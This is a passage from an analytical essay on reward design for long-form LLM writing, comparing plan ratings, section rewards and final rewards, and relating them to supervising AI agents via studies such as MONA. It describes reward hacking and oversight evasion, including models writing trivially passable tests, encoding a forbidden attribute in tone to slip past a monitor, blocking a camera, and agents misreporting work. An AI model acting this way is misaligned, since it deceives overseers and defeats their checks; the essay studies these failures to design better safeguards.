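| Whole-story reward, with published stories added | 52.1 | 44.1 |

No training story was longer than 4,000 words, but the improvement carried over to requests for three times that length. For the longest requests, the model wrote about 72 per cent of the words requested. Each row comes from a single training run, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

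Two human raters confirmed the gain over the original model. The trained model won 67.5 per cent of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 55 to 80. The raters also complained of overly heavy language and details that contradicted each other.

LongWriter-Zero came last of 15 in a ranking on the POLARIS test prompts. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it wrote far too much and repeated itself. Training on a whole-text reward can evidently work well on one set of tests and poorly on another.

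POLARIS cost under $500 to train, including about $60 for the judge. One pass through its prompts, with five stories for each, produces nearly 7,000 stories. People would need about 44,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work, to read that many 100,000-word novels. Training on final rewards at novel length therefore depends on an LLM judge that can score novels reliably, and GPT-4o's weak results on published novels suggest that this is hard.

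### What the theorem says about final rewards

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under certain conditions, learning from final rewards requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, even though a final reward seems to contain less information than a reward for every step.

The proof reconstructs the step rewards from the totals. Suppose a story has an opening, A or B, and an ending, X or Y, and its score is the sum of the scores for the two parts. If AX scores 7, BX scores 5 and AY scores 4, then A is worth 2 points more than B, and X is worth 3 more than Y. The unwritten story BY should therefore score 2. With more data and some noise, the same method becomes a least-squares fit.

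For a task of H steps, the error in the predicted score of a newly trained model is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(|R| / δ) / n)

Here n is the number of scored works, |R| is the number of possible reward functions, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, as the largest ratio, for any choice in any situation, of how often the new model makes that choice to how often the model that produced the data did.

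A polynomial bound can still require many novels. To keep this bound constant, n has to grow with the cube of H, so going from 10 chapters to 40 would take 64 times as many rated books. The bound describes the worst case, and a developer might need far fewer in practice.

Coverage is a bigger problem. In chess, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so the data can cover a position without covering every game that reaches it. In a novel, the situation before the last chapter includes all the preceding text, so covering the last chapter means covering the entire book. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write the exact text of each of a book's forty chapters, C is at least 2^40, or about a trillion. That makes the guarantee almost meaningless, and step rewards don't help because they need the same coverage.

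The theorem weakens the argument that final rewards must work less well than rewards for parts simply because each one is a single number, but it doesn't show that a practical number of book ratings would be enough. It also counts rated works rather than hours spent rating, so it leaves out the main practical advantage of rating plans, which is that they take less time to rate than books.

### Rewarding the sections of a report

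*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rewards for parts with one reward for the whole. Its models write research reports, not stories, and receive the outline in advance. A report has three to six sections of about 1,500 tokens each.

To train with section rewards, the model writes eight versions of one section, all following the same earlier text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each from 0 to 5 for adherence to the section title, coherence with the preceding text and relevance to the user's question. GRPO then compares the averages of the three scores. In the other condition, GRPO uses one reward for the entire report. The table gives the results on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing scored out of 100:

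| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| One score for the whole report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| Three scores per section | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

Section rewards outperform the whole-report reward with all three models, but the comparison changes both the unit being scored and the criteria. With Qwen3-32B, the full method scores 2.81 points higher than training on the whole-report reward. Scoring by section accounts for only 0.45 points of that gain, and the three criteria account for the rest. With the two smaller models, scoring by section accounts for about half the gain. The whole-report reward also came from a different prompt, which asked about usability, relevance and fluency. A fairer test would score the whole report on the same three criteria used for the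 sections.

Xu and colleagues come closer to this in another experiment with Qwen3-8B. They scored each section on the three criteria, added up the scores and gave every section the same credit. This scored 34.16, so keeping each section's credit separate contributed 1.45 of the 2.19 points gained over the whole-report reward. On WritingBench, it contributed 1.8 of 6.9 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the models may have learned Gemini's preferences specifically. When a Qwen model judged the Qwen3-8B reports instead, the lead over the whole-report reward fell from 2.19 points to 1.19, and the lead on insight fell from 3.15 to 0.21.

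People also preferred the reports written with section rewards, but probably by less than the paper's mean ranks suggest. Three annotators ranked three reports for each of 100 questions, one from each training condition and one from the untrained model. The paper gives mean ranks of 1.84 for section rewards, 2.41 for the whole-report reward and 2.72 for no training. These average 2.32, but rankings of three items without ties must average 2. The win rates in the appendix imply ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which would reduce the lead over the whole-report reward from 0.57 to 0.16. Section rewards won 56 per cent of comparisons with the whole-report reward, only slightly more than chance could plausibly produce.

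The score also depends on the number of sections. With Qwen3-8B, it rose from 34.26 for two sections to 36.95 for six, then fell to 33.20 for eight. Xu and colleagues suggest that too few sections leave the reward sparse, while too many make the report less coherent. The best number for a novel is hard to infer from 6,000-token reports, but novels probably involve the same trade-off.

### A clue in chapter 2

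Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for preferring section rewards. If the reward for the whole is the sum of the rewards for its sections, training adjusts the model's choices in section t in proportion to

r_t + (the rewards of all the other sections)

They treat the second term as interference and drop it, which leaves only r_t. Dropping the scores of earlier sections is right, because those scores are already fixed. When the model writes chapter 20, the scores of chapters 1 to 19 add noise to the training signal without helping to identify which version of chapter 20 is better.

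Later chapters are different because their quality can depend on the present one. Suppose that Dana's story has 20 chapters. In chapter 2, she borrows a pencil from Milan and sees a notebook full of figures in his pocket. In chapter 20, he writes in the true figure from memory, and she realises that he has kept the real weights in that notebook for eleven years. The notebook slows chapter 2 down a little but makes the ending much better:

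| Version | Chapter 2 | Chapter 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the notebook | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Without the notebook | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.6 |

The model learns to leave the notebook out if it is rewarded for chapter 2 alone. Rewarding the whole book teaches it to include the notebook, but slowly. If each chapter's score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, a developer would need about forty books with the notebook and forty without before the one-point difference was twice its standard error.

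The coherence score doesn't solve this, because it judges each section only against earlier ones. It may reward chapter 20 for using the notebook, but it gives chapter 2 no credit for introducing it. Xu and colleagues' training could not have revealed the problem either, because the model practised one section at a time, with reference text in place of its own earlier sections, and never wrote the sections that followed. Little may depend on clues in a four-section report, but many novels are built on them.

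One compromise is to credit each chapter with its own score and the scores of all later chapters. On average, this removes about half of the other chapters' scores without losing any credit. But it helps least at the beginning of the book, where an author plants most of the clues. For chapter 2, it removes only the score of chapter 1.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that a developer can instead use the advantage of each step as its reward. The advantage is the final result expected after the step minus the result expected from what the model usually does at that point. If the model includes the notebook half the time, including it has an advantage of +0.5, and leaving it out has an advantage of −0.5. Estimating these values takes a lot of computation for a novel, because the model has to finish the book several times from chapter 2, much as SuperWriter finishes several drafts of each plan.

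A plan makes it easier to credit a chapter for its connection to another. If the outline mentions the notebook in both chapters, a rater can judge the connection in a minute. The reward for chapter 2 then only has to depend on whether the notebook appears. Xu and colleagues' adherence score measures only whether a section keeps to its title, but a judge with a chapter plan could check for particular events. Rewards for chapters can therefore work better when the plan has been rewarded separately.

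### Rewarding the outline as well as the text

In *AgentCPM-Report*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model to research and write reports. The model first imitates examples, then practises planning, searching, writing and deciding when to stop, with a separate reward for each. The planning reward covers the plan's logic and clarity, the accuracy of its content, and simple properties such as the number of sections. In the last stage, the only reward is for the finished report.

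| Stage | Overall | Insight | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 46.73 | 48.10 | 41.79 |
| Rewards for parts | 48.81 | 51.36 | 42.25 |
| Reward for the whole report | 50.11 | 52.64 | 44.17 |

Most of the gain in insight came with the rewards for parts, and most of the gain in readability came with the final reward. The readability result seems plausible, since a reader experiences a report as a whole. But the stages always ran in this order, so the final reward might have produced some of the earlier gains had it come first. The results also don't show how much the planning reward contributed, because the model practised all four skills in the same stage.

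The researchers added the final stage because good paragraphs do not guarantee a coherent report. This stage also lets the model depart from the larger model's examples that it was trained to imitate.

In *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) reward the outline and the text at the same time. Their method, StructPO, trains a model to write the introduction to a scientific paper in four sections: background, problem, method and contributions. The model writes an outline and then the text for each section, eight parts in all.

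The reward for an outline depends on how closely it matches an outline of the real introduction. The program calculates the reward from the harmonic mean of two scores, one for how much of the generated outline has a counterpart in the real one, and one for the reverse. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, their harmonic mean is 0.69. If the generated outline has four sentences and the real one has five, the program multiplies this mean by 0.8, for a reward of 0.55.

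This works for introductions because the real paper has one. Like Gurung and Lapata's reward, it needs an existing text to compare with, so it can't score outlines for a new story.

StructPO's way of combining the rewards is more useful for fiction. For each part, it calculates

λ × (score of the whole) + (1 − λ) × (score of the part)

with both scores measured in standard deviations above or below the group's average. Suppose that an outline is one standard deviation above average, but the text written from it is half a standard deviation below. With λ at 0.5, the outline gets a credit of 0.25, so training still encourages it, though less than the outline's own score would. The method also penalises a part of the draft if the model's own revision improves it a lot, which teaches the model to get it right the first time.

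### How a planner learns to please its rater

A model trained on plan ratings learns whatever raises the ratings, including some things that also make better books and some that only appeal to the rater.

Suppose the model writes a group of outlines for Dana's story, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the rater's scale. Half of them announce a devastating twist, and the rater adds half a point to each of those for the announcement. The correlation between ratings and quality is then 0.77, so training should improve the outlines. But the announcements account for 41 per cent of the variance in the ratings, so the model also learns to announce more twists.

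After more training, the outlines may be nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If they still vary as much as before in how obviously they signal their twists, the correlation between rating and quality falls to 0.37, even though the rater's taste has not changed. A developer who found the plan rating valid before training would not notice the drop without checking again.

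Vague outlines are another likely result. A rater who deducts points for plot holes will find few in an outline that doesn't explain how characters discover things. Rajendhran and colleagues had a similar problem with finished stories, where short ones got inflated scores because they contained fewer sentences to fault. The researchers reduced the reward for short stories, so that a story at a quarter of its target length gets half the reward it would otherwise earn.

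Other examples come from rewards for finished texts. LongWriter-Zero learned to open stories with phrases such as "Early morning", to reach the target length by repeating itself with slight changes, and to insert expert-sounding words. When Rajendhran and colleagues rewarded the strengths in their rubric, models began to write purple prose. The researchers added a penalty for this, but human raters still found the trained model's language too heavy.

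The evidence about plans is less direct. Gurung and Lapata's trained model earned the full reward for a poor plan, but that reward came from predicting a real chapter, not from a plan rater. Zhu and colleagues trained only briefly on people's opinions of plots, and a model judged the results without any stories. These studies don't show how quickly a planner would learn to exploit its rater.

StructPO's results show what a developer might see when a reward stops being informative. Its automatic measures closely resemble its training rewards, since they cover similarity to the real introduction, length and structure. An LLM judge scored other qualities, such as soundness and presentation:

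| Model | Automatic measures (sum of four) | LLM judge (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| StructPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.417 | 3.188 |
| StructPO, Qwen3-8B | 3.426 | 3.488 |
| StructPO, Qwen3-32B | 3.422 | 3.818 |
| GPT-5.1, without this training | 3.334 | 3.847 |

The three trained models score almost the same on the automatic measures but differ widely according to the judge. All three also beat GPT-5.1 on the automatic measures, but the judge ranks GPT-5.1 above them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models exploited the reward, because smaller models may simply write less well. But a developer who looked only at the automatic measures would choose the wrong model, a problem Zhang and colleagues avoided by also reporting the judge's results.

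### Keeping plan ratings tied to the book

New raters make it harder for the planner to score well by catering to one rater's tastes. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that a reward model can go out of date during training, because the model being trained starts to write texts unlike those the reward model learned from. A developer can collect new ratings of the current outlines and retrain the reward model on them. Keeping one rater out of training also helps. If the training rater's scores keep rising while the other rater's do not, the planner is probably learning the training rater's tastes. POLARIS uses different judges for training and for most of its tests, but two LLM judges may both overrate twists, so some of the new raters should be people.

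Rating outlines can't show whether the finished stories have improved, even if the rater is new. Wu and colleagues recommend regular human checks to find new ways in which a model exploits its reward. For a planner, these checks should include finished stories. The developer can take outlines the planner wrote before and after training, have the same unchanged model write a story from each, and ask readers which story is better without telling them which outline each came from.

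With 100 pairs, a result of 60 to 40 is two standard errors from an even split. Reading 100 pairs takes about 38 hours if each story is 3,000 words long, but would take nearly 1,300 hours if each were a 100,000-word novel. A developer could therefore compare only a few pairs of novels and would have to look for obvious faults, such as the same announced twist in every book.

The third safeguard is to keep rewarding the finished book during training. Suppose an outline with a devastating twist is rated one standard deviation above average as a plan, but the stories written from it are rated 0.8 standard deviations below average. Under StructPO's formula, with λ at 0.5, the outline still gets a credit of 0.1. With λ at 0.6, the credit is −0.08, and training begins to discourage it. The right balance depends on how far the developer trusts each rating.

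Giving every outline a final reward would mean writing a story from each one, which plan ratings were meant to avoid. The developer could instead have the model write stories from one outline in ten and give more weight to the final reward for those, or train on plan ratings first and finish with a shorter stage on final rewards, as *AgentCPM-Report* does. Either way, the final reward needs a judge whose preferences differ from the plan rater's. If the same LLM gives high scores to announced twists in outlines and pounding hearts in chapters, combining its two scores won't correct either preference.

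## The comparison with supervising long tasks done by AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or moving money. A developer who trains an agent to do a week of research has much the same choice as one who trains a model to write novels. A person can review the agent's plan in minutes, or wait for a result that may take days to produce and hours to check.

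Suppose that the factory in Dana's story were real, and that its owners asked an agent to repay the farmers. The stages would match like this:

| Writing a novel | Work by an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Task description | Repay the farmers for eleven years of light weights |
| Outline | Proposed plan | Collect the tickets, correct the weights, total the debt to each farmer, check the totals, send the payments |
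| Chapter plan | Instructions for a subtask | Divide each recorded weight by 0.98 and multiply the difference by that year's price |
| Chapter | Completed subtask | A list of corrected weights |
| Book | Finished result | The money in the farmers' accounts |

This comparison is only an analogy, and a result about outlines may not hold for plans for making payments, or vice versa. But researchers have tested some of the same ideas on mathematics, programming and research, so readers can check where the two kinds of work give similar results.

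### The case for supervising steps

Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argued for process-based supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun. They point out that people often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

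One advantage of judging steps is that it works even when nobody can observe the outcome in time. For example, supervisors can't wait thirty years to grade a forecast of a policy's effects over that period. Novels are a mild case, since the outcome takes hours to judge instead of decades.

The other advantage of rewarding steps is that it is harder to game. An outcome measure usually stands in for what people want, and a system trained on it learns to score well by whatever means. If the factory's owners rewarded the agent for a low number of complaints, it could learn to overpay the farmers who complain most. If a reviewer instead rewards each step for being a sensible way to work out a debt, the agent gets no reward for overpaying, as long as the reviewer recognises it.

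That condition is hard to meet. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips. A program can optimise a chip's layout using measures such as power consumption and area, but judging the steps of the design takes detailed expert knowledge. Similarly, most readers can say whether they enjoyed a novel, but far fewer could tell from a ten-line outline whether they would enjoy it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect pressure in the other direction, toward training a whole system on one final measure, because this almost always improves that measure. In the process, the system's parts stop having clear individual meanings. LongWriter-Zero may be a small example of this, since its ghost story contradicted its plan.

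A reader commenting on Ought's post objects that people's limited time for supervision may be better spent specifying the outcome more precisely. For fiction, that would mean having readers help improve the judge of finished books instead of rating outlines. Whether this would work better depends on how good such a judge can become, and the results for published novels are not encouraging so far.

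### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of school mathematics problems. They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of correct answers in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

Some versions of the model learned only from whether their final answers were right. Others learned to imitate complete worked solutions, which is a form of process-based supervision. To answer a problem, each version wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose. In the table, a reward model trained only on final answers made the choice:

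| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers and training on worked solutions led to similar numbers of wrong answers. A final answer is a label of one to four tokens, while a worked solution runs to hundreds, so outcome-based supervision needed much less labelling to reach similar accuracy on final answers. But it led to worse reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model trained on final answers reached the correct total of 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

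The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent in the first row falls to 7.9 if both annotators must find a mistake, and rises to 31.7 if only one must. For the second row, the range is 4.8 to 18.0.

A reward model trained only on final answers can also learn to judge some of the steps that lead to them. Uesato and colleagues' model agreed with the annotators' judgements of individual steps 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train a model that had never seen the worked solutions, the share of correct answers reached through a wrong step fell to 5.5 per cent.

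They doubt this would happen outside mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other work, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into saying they are satisfied. A novel with a plot hole can also earn a good rating, so a reward model trained on book ratings might learn little about plot holes.

Process supervision clearly did better in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but that paper used different problems and models, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Both date from a time when language models still made many mistakes in ordinary calculations, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The distinction between a right answer and a sound method still matters, though. If the agent at the factory can't read some of the tickets and makes up weights so that the total matches the expected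 sum, checking the total won't reveal the made-up weights.

### MONA: rewarding a step for its expected value

Rewarding each step does not by itself prevent a model from gaming the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards that follow. It can therefore learn to take an early step that makes later steps easier to score well on, even if that step makes the work worse.

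If an LLM judge deducts points for contradictions at the end of the book, a novelist model might learn not to state anybody's age, address or year of birth in the opening chapters, so that later chapters can't contradict them. No single chapter would break a rule, but the book as a whole would become vague.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning a strategy that earns an undeserved reward only through several steps together. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what the model maximises at step t:

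- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …
- MONA: r_t + a_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The new term, a_t, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

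The extra term can change which version of chapter 2 in Dana's story scores higher. Including the notebook lowers the chapter's score from 4.0 to 3.8, but a rater who has read the outline knows that the notebook returns in chapter 20 and might add 1.0 for it. The version with the notebook then scores 4.8, compared with 4.0 for the version without it. The rater's estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since anything above 0.2 is enough.

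Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an LLM from Google, on tasks with two steps. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. An LLM checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, for instance tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

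The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

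The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher, it described a small gap between income and expenses as a sign of very low debt. For an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that the margin "needs careful consideration". The monitor didn't penalise this wording, and the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

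The last setting was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well. Even with very noisy estimates, though, there was a range of distances it could look ahead and complete the task without blocking the camera.

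### What MONA costs and what it cannot prevent

MONA reduces measured performance somewhat, almost by definition, because it is not designed to maximise the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

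This may harm fiction more than loan decisions. A very good novel can sound dull or absurd in summary, and a planner that learns only from what raters approve in advance will not learn to write outlines for such novels. Ordinary training on finished books could teach the planner to write them, if the judge recognised that the books were good.

MONA also does not help when a single step is enough to mislead the rater. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that contained the expected answers and calculated nothing. An outline that announces "a devastating twist" creates the same kind of problem, because the announcement raises the rating immediately. Changing how the model values future rewards will not fix this, but asking the rater more specific questions may.

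Another result from Farquhar and colleagues bears on whether to rate a plan or the text written from it. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's estimate with an actual outcome. A fixed copy of the model made a decision on each rewritten application, and the quality of that decision became the reward for the rewriting. With this reward, the model went back to hiding the nationality in the tone of its rewrites.

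SuperWriter also scores its plans by the texts that follow from them, so its planner could learn to produce plans whose texts score highly with the judge without being better. Following the advice to keep rewarding finished books during training carries the same risk. I would accept it for novels, because human readers can check a sample of the books and the worst likely result is a bad novel.

Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future agents whose strategies people can't follow. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead. They also advised dividing the work into the largest steps that people can judge accurately, and this advice applies more widely. In long fiction, such a step is probably an outline or a chapter, since few raters could usefully judge the value of one sentence to a whole novel.

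### Research ideas before and after the work

MONA relies on an overseer who can recognise a promising step in advance. The most direct evidence on whether experts can do this comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study by the same team, experts rated proposals for research on language models, and they rated those written by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those written by people. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out one idea each, of which 19 came from people and 24 from the agent.

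Participants chose the topics they could work on, but the ideas were assigned to them at random and without the source. They spent 103 hours on average doing the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers. The scores run from 1 to 10:

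| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four qualities. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. A developer choosing between the two sources by the early ratings would have picked the agent, but the finished papers don't support that choice.

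The ratings were no better at picking out the best ideas from one source. The correlation between the overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. This is close to the measurement that is missing for novels, because it compares ratings of plans from the same source with different reviewers' ratings of the finished work. But the estimates are very imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ones, so the ratings of plans could be useless or quite good predictors. Both intervals include 0.19, the validity at which rating 78 outlines becomes as useful as reading two novels.

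Poor plan adherence does not seem to explain the fall. Reviewers scored the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas), and participants made about three changes per project in both groups. In six of the AI projects, participants swapped the proposed human evaluation for an automatic one, which reviewers then criticised. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

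The comments suggest a different explanation. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak measurements that the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked.

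Someone who rates an outline that describes a moving reconciliation makes the same kind of assumption. If models are better at describing such scenes in an outline than at writing them, their outlines will look better than their books, and comparisons between human and model outlines will favour the models. The gap may not be as large in fiction as in research, but it would be easy to look for by having the same writer turn both kinds of outline into stories.

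### Plans that people trust too easily

The reviewers in that study were experts with plenty of time. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well ordinary users judge an agent's plans. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and booking a trip. Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three had faults. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

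Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to give the right outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 87 per cent on average trusted the faulty ones and 87 per cent trusted the correct ones, so asking these users about a plan did not protect them from faulty ones.

When people could edit the plans, they improved one faulty plan, in which a single step contained two currency transactions, but made all three correct plans worse. Average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. An approval stage can therefore do harm if it encourages people to change things that were right.

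The quality of a plan, as the researchers judged it, did matter. The agent completed 1.8 per cent of tasks with low-quality plans, 59 per cent with medium-quality plans and 66.7 per cent with high-quality plans. But the plans were for different tasks, so part of this difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. Comparisons between writing systems have a similar problem, because they mix the effect of the outline with the effects of other differences between the systems.

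The three correct plans also led to very different results when nobody edited them or checked the actions. The agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the alarm and 98 per cent with the flight, but only 6 per cent with the trip to Japan, where it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could check each action, the success rate for the trip rose only to 23 per cent.

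The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, so current agents would probably do better on all six tasks. People's trust may not have improved in the same way, because a better model writes more convincing plans, even when they are wrong. The participants also had only a small bonus at stake, rather than their own savings.

### Training on a checklist for plans

If people judge plans badly without help, a checklist may do better. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to plan research by having another copy of it fill in a checklist. They made the checklists from published papers:

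1. An LLM reads a paper and describes the problem that its authors faced, without giving away the solution.
2. It lists features that a valid plan for this problem must have, and another LLM keeps the best ten.
3. The model in training sees only the problem and writes a plan.
4. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plan and the checklist. A feature counts only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general standards, such as being specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws.
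5. The share of features that count becomes the reward for GRPO. A plan that satisfies seven out of ten gets 0.7.

The grader is no more capable than the model it grades, but it has the checklist, and checking a plan for ten features is easier than writing a plan that has them. For example, a plan for a system that keeps software instructions up to date should include a rule for deciding when to stop revising. The problem description doesn't include this requirement, so the planner has to come up with it.

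In a 225-hour study, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 per cent of the research goals. They also approved 84 per cent of the checklist items. In medicine and other fields, where several leading LLMs did the grading, the trained model scored 12 to 22 per cent higher than the original model.

Longer plans satisfy more items, and early versions of the model soon learned to write them. The researchers then strictly limited the length of the final plan, but not how long the model could think beforehand. The same limit would suit outlines, since an outline that tries to include everything can satisfy a rater with a list of questions.

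This method could work for fiction. From a published version of Dana's story, a model might extract the problem (a fraud that has gone unnoticed for eleven years) and checklist items such as "explains why nobody compared the weight with another scale". That would be more flexible than Gurung and Lapata's reward, which favours plans that help predict the novelist's exact words. However, some items would still reflect one novelist's choices, so a good outline with a different solution would lose points on them.

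The experts judged the plans without carrying them out. They thought the trained model's plans were more likely to lead to good results, but Si and colleagues' reviewers had also expected good results from the AI ideas. Zhu and colleagues' training has the same limitation because it used opinions of plots. Both models learned to write plans that look better, but it is still unknown whether the finished work would also be better.

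### Where the analogy breaks down

A developer can delete a bad chapter and ask for another, but the factory's agent can't reliably recover money that it has sent to the wrong people. This makes a plan check more valuable for the agent than for the novel, even if the reviewer is no better at it. Suppose that one plan in ten is bad and that a reviewer catches a third of the bad ones in ten minutes. If a bad payment plan costs the factory $50,000, the check saves an average of about $1,700. A bad outline wastes a $50 novel and 6.4 hours of reading at $20 an hour, so the same check saves about $6, against $3 for the reviewer's time. (All these prices and rates are invented.)

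The difference also affects training. Best-of-n selection, SuperWriter's tree and GRPO all involve making many attempts and comparing the results. For novels, failed attempts waste only computing and reading time. An agent can practise payments in a simulation, but Goel and colleagues point out that nobody can build an accurate simulator for much of medicine, and that learning by trial and error in the real world could be unethical. For such tasks, plan ratings may be the only feedback available before the agent acts.

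Many other agent tasks have an objective test of the result, which fiction lacks. A developer can check whether a program runs, and the factory can compare the agent's payments with its accounts. Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. By that rule, a developer should rely less on plan ratings for routine programming than for novels. The rule doesn't apply if the agent can influence the test, as it could in the programming experiment with MONA.

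Agents and novelist models also differ in what a reviewer can see. Chapters may follow the outline less closely as a book goes on, but a reviewer can find out by comparing the two, because nothing in a novel happens outside the text. An agent, however, can report that it corrected every ticket when it corrected half of them and estimated the rest. Approving the plan doesn't prevent this, so somebody also has to check the record of what the agent did, preferably before any step that can't be undone. In the loan experiment, the rewritten applications seemed to comply with the rule, so reading the agent's own text may not be enough. Uesato and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily represent how it reached its answer.

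The other large difference is that much of what readers value in fiction is the execution. If the agent sends the right amounts to the right farmers, it doesn't matter how elegantly it did so, but a novel that contains every event in its outline can still be unreadable. In *WebNovelBench*, the quality of the text depended heavily on which model wrote it.

Even so, execution matters more in agents' work than the comparison suggests. The trip to Japan failed because the agent made mistakes in following a correct plan, and better agents should make fewer such mistakes. The AI research ideas lost their lead once people had carried them out, even though people followed them fairly closely, because a plan for an experiment can't contain its result. A story written from an outline can fail in similar ways, since the model may write a scene badly, and a scene that it writes well may still not move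 anyone.

### Which findings could carry over

The methods for measuring plan ratings should transfer almost unchanged. Si and colleagues had each idea carried out once, by one person, so the idea's effect on a project's score can't be separated from the researcher's. Carrying out each idea several times, like the several drafts per outline proposed for fiction, would separate the two. But it would have taken far more work, since the 43 projects alone took about 4,400 hours, compared with about 160 hours for reviewing. Si and colleagues hope that agents will eventually carry out research ideas reliably, which would make repeated attempts practical. Repeated drafts are already practical in fiction, because models do the writing and most of the remaining work is reading.

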